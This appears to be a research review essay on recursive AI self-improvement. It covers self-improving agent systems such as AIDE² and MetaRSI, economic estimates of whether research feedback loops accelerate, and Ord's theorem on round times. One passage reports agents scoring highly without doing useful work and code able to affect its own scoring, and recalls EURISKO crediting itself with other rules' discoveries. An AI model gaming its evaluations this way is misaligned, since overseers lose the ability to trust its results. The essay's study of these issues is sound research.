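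An agent that solves fewer problems than another may still produce better descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform.

*Hyperagents* tested improvers directly by freezing each one, letting it produce up to 50 new agents from the same starting agent, and measuring how much better the best new agent was. The agents had to grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems, a task new to all the improvers. In the typical run, the original improver produced no improvement. Improvers that had evolved while working on reviews of research papers and on robot training produced large gains. A further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than from the agent that came with it.

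This is good evidence that an AI system can improve the part of itself that designs improvements. But the starting agent had scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so an improver could make a lot of progress just by fixing the format. On programming tasks, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was already well suited to improving itself on them. The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

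Srikanth and colleagues tried a harder version of the same comparison with a system called AIDE². Its outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does AI research tasks on a fixed budget. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. Drucker's prediction of far more dead AIs than live ones was roughly right, but the failed rewrites did no harm because the system always kept its best version.

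Some accepted rewrites changed the inner agent's memory. The agent originally reread the full history of its attempts at every step. After the changes, it read a short summary, plus a few recurring error messages if bugs had caused at least 15 per cent of its attempts to fail. On some tasks this shortened the text about fiftyfold, which left more of the budget for trying ideas.

Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. This is little evidence about recursion, because the outer agent was human-built and never changed. So the researchers ran what they call an ignition test. They gave the outer agent's job to an improved inner agent in three runs and to the human-built agent in three others, starting from the same point each time. The improved agent's average final score was 0.780, and the human-built agent's was 0.782. The improved agent reached its final level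 in about 20 steps instead of 40, which would be an important gain if it were real, but the runs varied too much to tell, and more runs would have been too expensive.

### An improved improver with shrinking gains

The clearest result so far comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The MetaRSI system can change an AI's training data, the code around its language model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A scheduler decides which of these to change next. The system runs in periods called terms, each with a fixed budget, and after each term another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions.

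Tan and colleagues applied this to a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which filled every role. After the first term, they made two copies of the improved system and continued one with the original improver and the other with the rewritten one, under the same budget. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained, averaged over four sets of tasks: two of programming and computer tasks, one of science questions and one of mathematics problems.

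| Term | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

In the second term, the rewritten improver gained nearly one and a half times as much as the original from the same starting point. Liu and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison, and the result supports the premise that self-improvement can produce a better improver. The comparison slightly favors the rewritten improver, because rewriting it had a separate budget.

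Yet the gains shrank quickly in both cases, although a better improver made each one larger. Six leading models, whose weights the system couldn't change, showed the same pattern, gaining 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points on average in three terms. By then they averaged 91.3 per cent, so there wasn't much left to gain on that test. This explanation works less well for the Qwen model, which still averaged only about 66 per cent after five terms.

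Tan and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that a closed system of this kind is an amplifier. It can rearrange and strengthen abilities the model already has, but new knowledge must come from outside, much as Benthall argued. This explanation fits their results, though it understates what an AI can learn from its own experiments, as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself.

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason why self-improvement levels off. They argue that to redesign itself completely, a system needs an adequate description of itself that it can simulate and change. Language models can report some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have anything like full access to how they work. If a system's access is below some threshold, its improvement may remain partial or depend on outside help.

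This may be true of complete self-redesign, but the reply to Aleksander applies here too, since MetaRSI improves a model's weights without requiring an understanding of what they do. Zhang and colleagues also point to a more immediate problem, which is that models revising their own answers without any outside check usually stop improving after a few rounds and sometimes get worse.

### What every system leaves unchanged

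All of these systems have an outside check that their designers try to keep out of their reach. AIDE², for example, shows the inner agent one set of scores and judges its rewrites by another. This seems to have worked. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent gained a high score without doing anything useful fell from 55 to 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for this.

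The separation was not perfect, however. One scoring program crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contained a patch for this bug. The patch was a real fix, but it also showed that the agent's code could affect how the system scored it. In EURISKO, a rule with that kind of access had credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

Newer systems have begun to change the tests too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey, improves its AI judges along with its agents, but it still uses known correct answers to decide when a new judge may replace an old one. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system in which a higher-level agent rewrites the strategy of the agent that makes the changes, but a fixed part of the system remains above both agents.

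A fixed test also restricts what a system can learn to do. Tan and colleagues looked at 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent evaluated changes using something a machine can check, such as software tests or an answer key. There is much less evidence about the harder-to-check work that Salvaggio had in mind.

The most important fixed part is usually the language model, which does most of the reasoning in these systems. All of them except MetaRSI leave its weights unchanged. Rewriting the code around a model is like giving an engineer better notes and working habits, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to improve the engineer's brain. Even MetaRSI trains every new version from the same base model and makes only limited changes to it. MetaRSI's shrinking gains and the successes of these systems are therefore only weak evidence about whether an AI that could design and train entirely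 new models would keep accelerating.

The table compares the main systems.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed | Results | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules | A small protected core | Won two war-game tournaments with Lenat's help | Ran out of useful changes |
| Gödel machine | Any of its code, if it can prove the change worthwhile | Its hardware | A theoretical design, impractical so far | None to measure |
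| STOP | The program that improves other programs | Language model and test problems | Better on average with GPT-4, worse with GPT-3.5 | Direction depended on the model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools and working methods | Language model, selection rules and tests | SWE-bench tasks solved: 20 to 50 per cent | Better results than when the original agent wrote every change |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs, including part of Gemini's training | Its own search method and the tests | Gemini's training time fell by about 1 per cent | No test of a better improver |
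| ALMA | Another agent's memory | Designer, game-playing agent, selection rules and tests | Average success: 6.1 to 12.3 per cent with GPT-5-nano | Designer never changed |
| Hyperagents | An agent and its improver | Language model, selection rules and tests | Polyglot tasks solved: 8.4 to 26.7 per cent | Evolved improvers did better on a new task |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Language models, outer agent and hidden tests | Score on research tasks: 0.703 to 0.778 | Fewer accepted changes in the second half; ignition test inconclusive |
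| MetaRSI | Training data, code, weights and scheduler | Tests, release rule and outermost agent | Average score: about 40 to 66 per cent over five terms | Better improver, but gains fell from 10.9 to 1.4 points a term |

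## Whether each improvement makes enough further improvement possible

MetaRSI's rewritten improver did better than the original, but its gains still shrank from one term to the next. Whether the gains from an AI company's whole research loop would also shrink depends on its returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky identified this as the key issue in 2013, before there was any automated AI research to measure. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from what AI companies had published, and found the loop too weak to keep accelerating by itself, though by less than a factor of two. Other estimates range from far too weak to strong enough.

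### When a loop keeps accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, and each arrow has its own elasticity. They multiply the elasticities around each loop and add up the results. However many loops there are, acceleration sustains itself only if the total is more than one.

Suppose that making a company's algorithms 1 per cent more efficient makes its models 2 per cent more capable, and that models 1 per cent more capable speed up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.3 per cent. This loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, because they give researchers more to build on but leave fewer easy ideas to find. If the net effect of these two adds 0.3, the total is 0.9, and the percentage growth rate falls by about 7 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

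Now suppose that efficient algorithms also let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which adds a loop with a strength of 0.2. The total is then 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling. A fairly small loop can therefore determine whether growth speeds up. A single weak link can too, because if better models stopped helping with research, the main loop would have a strength of zero, however capable the models became.

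The elasticities can also change as AI improves. A total above one may therefore produce a spurt of growth that later dies down.

### The 15 per cent threshold

To apply the condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three numbers.

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1.

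The second number is how much capability a gain in efficiency brings. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to place models on a single scale. Multiplying training compute (the computing power used to train a model) by about 2.7 has typically added 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same.

The loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet this threshold.

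At the threshold, a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research effort as the last. A doubling adds about 4.5 points, and the effort needed rises by around 15 per cent with each point, so it roughly doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore provides just enough extra research effort for the next.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the figure, so they estimated it from a survey. They assume that AI had not clearly made engineers faster when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen rises of 9 per cent multiply productivity by four, so they estimate that each point raises productivity by 9 per cent. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research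 effort by only about 48 per cent. If progress is proportional to effort, the next doubling takes about 35 per cent longer.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their gains. In a separate survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, or 2 to 4 per cent a point. The fourfold figure also describes only people's own work, and research needs experiments as well. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by only about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

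However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a 19 per cent gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, for which they list several estimates. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

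| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 42 per cent |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 18 per cent |
| Initial training in general (the figure they use) | 3 times | 15 per cent |
| The whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 13 per cent |
| The whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 7 per cent |

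With the last estimate, 9 per cent a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, so we can't tell from the calibration whether the loop is above or below the threshold. The calibration is more useful for identifying which figures matter, and AI companies could publish most of them.

It also leaves out money. A company that earns more from better models can buy more chips, which speeds up its research again. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower, but progress could accelerate through them even if the software loop stayed below one.

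### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the disagreement is probably about the model's inputs. Their paper describes a second way to estimate the missing figure, using spending instead of surveys. Older data suggest that one extra point has about the same value as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI. The value of more copies depends on how much of the research they do. If a company spends its money well, this can be estimated from the share of its research budget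 that it spends on running them.

If that share were 10 per cent, one extra point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop would be too weak by a factor of 5 to 10. This matches Naam's range, though he may have reached it another way. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, because no company publishes the real share, which is probably also changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running AIs took half of the research budget, the loop would be too weak by a factor of about two at most.

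*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other arguments. Naam argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research. He also argued that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace should take exponentially more money and computing power. He saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

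The last point has looked weaker since November, when METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. Smith cautions that METR relied on data that outsiders can't see.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responds more broadly to arguments like these in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), though he doesn't address Naam's calculation. He points out that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He attributes this to practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks AI research has many such problems, and gives the example of testing how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

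Naam and Patel could both be right, since a loop that is five times too weak today could become strong enough if AI learned to do much more of the research. AI's progress in mathematics shows that such a change can happen quickly. It is less clear that AI research would follow the same course, because a proof is either correct or incorrect, while a promising training method may work less well than expected on a larger model.

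### Returns in past research

Ideas have become harder to find in nearly every field that economists have examined. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. Ege Erdil and others (2024) and Eth and Davidson of Forethought (2025) similarly concluded that past discoveries in software and AI algorithms do not make new ones easy enough to sustain acceleration without other feedback loops.

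These findings don't rule out an explosion in which progress itself supplies more researchers. Research on Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which makes more than twenty doublings. Ideas were getting harder to find, but each doubling of research still went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had been able to design their successors, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, that ratio would have been more than enough for an explosion.

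By the same measure, AI algorithms have had a return of only about 1, since both efficiency and effort roughly tripled each year. Even this figure is doubtful, because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in training compute can't explain. Any error in the compute estimate therefore also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress, and companies have published little about the compute used to train their models since 2024.

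Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, also estimates that the returns are close to the boundary. It separates two kinds of progress: capability gains, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency gains, which let the same computing power do more of the tasks AI can already do. An explosion without more chips or people requires both to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that people still had to do would limit progress, while capability gains alone would force the company to spread the same chips across more work.

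Tadepalli finds that capability has probably been improving fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, while efficiency is close to the threshold. The acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. The pace of efficiency gains accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in this result, more than any other source, so better data on efficiency would narrow the range most.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Smith reports that they find AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, although, as with chips, how quickly the difficulty rises also matters.

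Falling prices suggest the opposite. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a hard science test. By mid-2026, a newer model could do about as well for 0.04 cents a question.

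If algorithms alone had caused this, a company could run thirteen times as many AI researchers on the same chips each year. But prices also fall when chips improve or sellers accept lower profits. The figure tracks the cost of using a model, which can fall without models becoming cheaper to train. Cheap copies of last year's model speed up research only if that model was good enough to do research.

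### Experiments and training runs

An AI company could have millions of AI researchers and too few chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully. A simple formula for research effort R shows how large the difference could be:

R = [½L^ρ + ½E^ρ]^(1/ρ).

L is the amount of AI labour and E is the computing power available for experiments. ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. Both L and E start at 1, and only L rises in the table.

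| AI labour | Hard to replace experiments (ρ = −1) | In between (ρ close to 0) | Easy to replace experiments (ρ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

In the first case, extra labour can at most double research effort, so the loop soon weakens. In the last case, research effort eventually grows almost in proportion to labour.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which case is closest to reality from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips will allow fewer and fewer useful experiments. Companies could learn more by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then comparing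 their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers what they would achieve with twice as many of each.

Experiments already take up most of the computing power used for AI research. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. AI systems doing research would have to share chips with their own experiments.

Small experiments can also mislead. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer as an example of a breakthrough whose benefits appear only at large scale. An automated researcher with a small budget might test such an idea, see little benefit and discard it.

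The final training run could become a bottleneck for a similar reason. Hans Gundlach and others found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible bottleneck with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until efficiency also reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000, after which further algorithmic improvements have no effect.

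They also suggest how algorithms might keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. Without that growth, AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. This is plausible, but past progress is a poor guide to how fast that search would go.

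### Data

AI models learn from data, and more efficient algorithms do not automatically supply more of it. Patel describes a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better architectures did.

Patel thinks this favors an explosion, though it could also count against one. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples. AI systems could do this work without waiting for people to write more books. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree. They think AI could help design more of the practice tasks that models learn from later in training, but that filtering probably gives only a one-time boost.

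Skills used outside the laboratory are harder for an AI to learn. It may need to see a job done many times before it can do it, and collecting examples for every occupation could take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this applies to today's algorithms, and that an explosion would replace them with algorithms that need less data. This argument works only if AI can discover the new algorithms with the data it already has, which is part of what the sceptics doubt.

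For this reason Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could quickly get better at optimising code and solving mathematics problems while improving slowly at messier work. Patel accepts that GPT-6 is uneven in this way, since it can solve a famous mathematics problem but can't edit his videos. He expects general learning methods to extend the gains to messier work, just as the transformer spread from translation to many other tasks.

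### Work that still needs people

An experiment from July 2026 compared what people and AI agents achieve as they spend more on the same problem. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Judging by contributors' answers, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but they made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run.

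Cunningham, who led the study, compares this to picking apples. The agents quickly collect the fruit within reach, but more time doesn't help them reach any higher. If they behave the same way elsewhere, running more copies will add little. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model, and a more capable agent might find improvements that these agents can't.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI will become central to developing AI, but that repetition and other losses will grow as companies add more agents and computing power. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is similarly doubtful about large groups of agents. In Jones's equation, a low λ would represent these losses.

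Amdahl's law also limits a company that automates only part of the research. If AI can speed up only one of two equally long steps in training a model, progress on that step may look explosive for a while, but the whole process can become at most twice as fast. Some methods are already close to a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its efficiency.

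### How the scale affects returns

In January 2018 a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that designing machines would probably show the same diminishing returns as chess, where added computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. Chess also shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the gains.

A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves at a constant pace by its rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent rise by 78 per cent a year. If its computing power grows tenfold each year, one person could see severely diminishing returns and another could see steady exponential progress in the same results.

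Epoch's index has the same ambiguity. If algorithms stay the same, raising a score by one point takes about 17 per cent more training compute, and raising it by twenty points takes about 22 times as much. Naam is right that steady progress on such a scale needs exponentially more resources, but whether this is a poor return depends on what the extra points let an AI do.

Ord notes that economists avoid the problem by modelling efficiency, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it in their calibration because capability appears twice in the loop, so its units cancel. If Epoch divided every point into ten, each new point would raise research effort by a tenth as much, but the same gain in efficiency would bring ten times as many points, so the strength of the loop would not change.

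Measuring intelligence on a different scale can't change whether growth reaches infinity by some date, unless the new scale has a ceiling, as a percentage of games won does. It can only make the growth look steeper or flatter. It is therefore more useful to ask how much sooner the next improvement arrives, which people can measure in months without agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

### Whether history rules out diminishing returns

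In 2008 Yudkowsky was tempted to say that history had ruled out the kind of diminishing returns that would produce a gradual rise. His evidence was mainly the evolution of the human brain. The history of research supports his view much less, since in many cases progress continued only because people kept putting more effort into it.

The recent estimates for AI are also surprisingly close to the threshold between stalling and exploding. Loops just above and just below it can produce much the same growth for many doublings, so a fairly gradual rise is a realistic possibility. The closeness may be partly accidental, because the return of 1 is the ratio of two rough guesses, each of a threefold yearly increase.

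No one has shown that Yudkowsky was wrong about a mind that redesigns itself. The measurements come from a period when people did most of the research, so they are weak evidence of what an AI might find once it could understand its own design. But his argument depends on historical evidence that diminishing returns are very unlikely, and current evidence leaves an explosion and a slowdown about equally plausible.

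## How the time needed for each round limits the growth

The equations behind most estimates of an explosion treat self-improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. In August 2026 Ord worked out how including the length of each round, which he calls the generation time, changes the predicted growth. He concluded that growth to infinity by a fixed date is much harder to get than the continuous equations suggest, but that growth that overtakes every exponential is not much harder to get.

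### A series of doublings with a floor under it

Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, so doubling the chips' speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of the fourth year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the researchers become infinitely fast.

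This is Ord's simplified version of a model from Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that it would fall faster if there were more computer scientists. Once machines could do computer science, cheaper computing would buy more of these scientists. The date at which the model reaches infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget buys, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but he thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

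Yudkowsky used a similar example in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), with simulated people whose chips double in speed after 18 months, then after another nine. He didn't think it realistic, and he noted that known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time. He also assumed that the researchers' robots and sensors would speed up along with their thoughts. Otherwise, the researchers would think faster but still have to wait for a factory that worked at its old pace.

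Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before, but every later one also takes three months. At the end of year four the researchers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on their speed rises sixteenfold a year, which is exponential growth.

A minimum time for each round prevents the researchers' speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still grows much faster than at the original pace. Without the minimum, the researchers become a million times faster in just under four years. With it, they need seven years and nine months. If every doubling took two years, as the first one did, they would need forty years.

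### Ord's theorem

Let Aₙ be the AI's capability after n rounds and Tₙ the time that round n takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + … add up without limit.

If the first condition fails, the AI completes only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the AI's capability at that date is finite. If the second condition fails, even infinitely many rounds add only a finite amount in total. Suppose the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, but add 1, ½, ¼ and so on to the AI's capability. All the rounds are over after four years, and the AI is only 2 units better than when it started.

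Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modelled computers that do research and use the results to make faster computers. He found that growth is exponential if a computer's speed is proportional to what the computers know, but reaches infinity if speed rises with the square of their knowledge. In the first case, the rounds take about 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. A million such rounds take only about 14 years, but the total has no upper limit as more rounds are added. In the second case, the rounds take about 1, ¼ and ⅑ of a year, and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 years.

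If every round of self-improvement takes the same amount of time, capability stays finite on every date, however large the gains become. Under the rule dA/dt = A², an AI improving continuously goes from a capability of 1 to infinity in one year. If it instead adds A² once a year, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The doubling time still falls from twelve months in the first round to about two in the fourth, so the only way to tell whether capability is heading to infinity is to look at how long each round takes.

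Ord uses two extreme cases to show how separate the two conditions are. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second process ever reaches infinity.

Under the condition drawn from Jones's equation, growth runs away if extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When that condition holds, a model in continuous time predicts infinite growth within a finite time, but if each round takes a fixed amount of time, growth keeps accelerating and stays finite.

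### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that keeps rising past every level, while singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists' models of AI research often make growth depend on a power of A, and in those models the two always occur together, since any power above 1 gives both. This is not true of every formula. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec tried the rate A(1 + log A), where log is the natural logarithm, and got growth that is super-exponential but not singular. Squaring the logarithmic factor made the growth singular.

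The table compares this rate with ordinary exponential growth and with a power slightly above 1, all starting from a capability of 1.

| Time | Rate A (exponential) | Rate A(1 + log A) (super-exponential, not singular) | Rate A^1.1 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 190 million | 35 |
| 5 | 148 | About 10⁶⁴ | 1,024 |
| 10 | 22,026 | About 10⁹⁵⁶⁵ | Infinite |

For most of the period, the growth that never reaches infinity is far ahead of the growth that does. Whether growth reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous or disruptive its first few years would be.

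Ord thinks a rate like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, so that it rises slightly as the community grows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed a similar network effect in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. In continuous time this is a narrow possibility, and a little duplicated work could rule it out. When each round takes time, similar growth no longer depends on such a special formula.

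Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year and about 80 million times as capable after two, but its capability would never become infinite. Someone who knew only the power-law models might conclude that it would.

### Why the scale mostly doesn't matter

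Switching to a logarithmic scale, such as chess's Elo ratings, can make exponential growth look like a straight line, but it can't change whether growth is singular. If A reaches infinity by some date, it must pass every power of 10 before then. Each power of 10 adds 1 to its base-10 logarithm, so the logarithm also rises without limit by that date. The same result follows from the theorem, because the round times don't depend on the scale, and gains that add up without limit on one scale also do so on the other.

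The exception is a scale with a maximum. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops failing, this figure becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

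### How long the rounds take now

Some loops in AI research take far longer than others. Pretraining is a model's initial training on a huge body of data, post-training is the later training that shapes its skills, and scaffolding is the code that lets a model use tools and manage its work.

| What the AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The method of manufacturing chips | Decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography, by Ord's rough estimate |
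| Pretraining | About three months for a leading model's training run in early 2025, with one to two years between leading models |
| Post-training | Ord gives no figure, and suggests that governments require companies to report it |
| Scaffolding | Seconds for a redesign, by Ord's estimate; about two hours for each rewrite that AIDE² proposed in 2026 |

AIDE² kept only seven of its 99 rewrites, so a successful round took more than a day.

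Ord expects loops that take only seconds to run out of gains if nothing else changes, as an agent would if it kept redesigning the scaffold around a fixed model. Fast loops therefore tend to fail the theorem's second condition, while slow loops tend to fail the first. Combining them doesn't obviously help. A new model may give the scaffold room to improve again, but if each model allows only a limited gain and takes at least some minimum time to train, the total gain by any date is still finite.

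Rounds could also get longer. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take more work. For example, an AI that works on month-long projects may need month-long tests.

Before Ord's paper appeared, Tom Davidson had considered the training problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argued that a company can use better algorithms to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. By his rough estimate, AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20 per cent longer than it would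 without retraining.

Davidson's simulations gave longer delays. In one set of runs, AI software went to infinity in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run took 30 days, and in 16 months if it took 100 days. He expected the shorter delay if companies had already shortened their training runs by the time AI took over the research.

These models still reach infinity because they set no minimum length for training, and Davidson acknowledged that some other limit would stop real progress first. Cutting a 100-day run to one day would use up a hundredfold gain in efficiency. Cutting it to one second would use up a more than eight-millionfold gain, if that were possible. Davidson makes a good case that training runs need not always take three months, as they do today. Ord's claim that there must be some minimum length is also very plausible, though nobody knows whether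 it is closer to a minute or a month.

### Ceilings and phases

Capability may also have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Below that level, Ord places the limit of what an intelligence could do with the resources of one solar system. Next come the limits of silicon chips and of neural networks, either of which may fall far short of what physics allows. Missing training data could hold back particular skills. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because an AI that has surpassed people can't learn from better human examples and has to produce its own. Self-improvement might also end early because of a weakness in the AI that started it, or because the system became too complex to improve.

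If an intelligence explosion can end at various ceilings below the limits of intelligence itself, two explosions might produce AIs of very different ability. Writers about superintelligence sometimes assume instead that an explosion would continue until it reached those limits.

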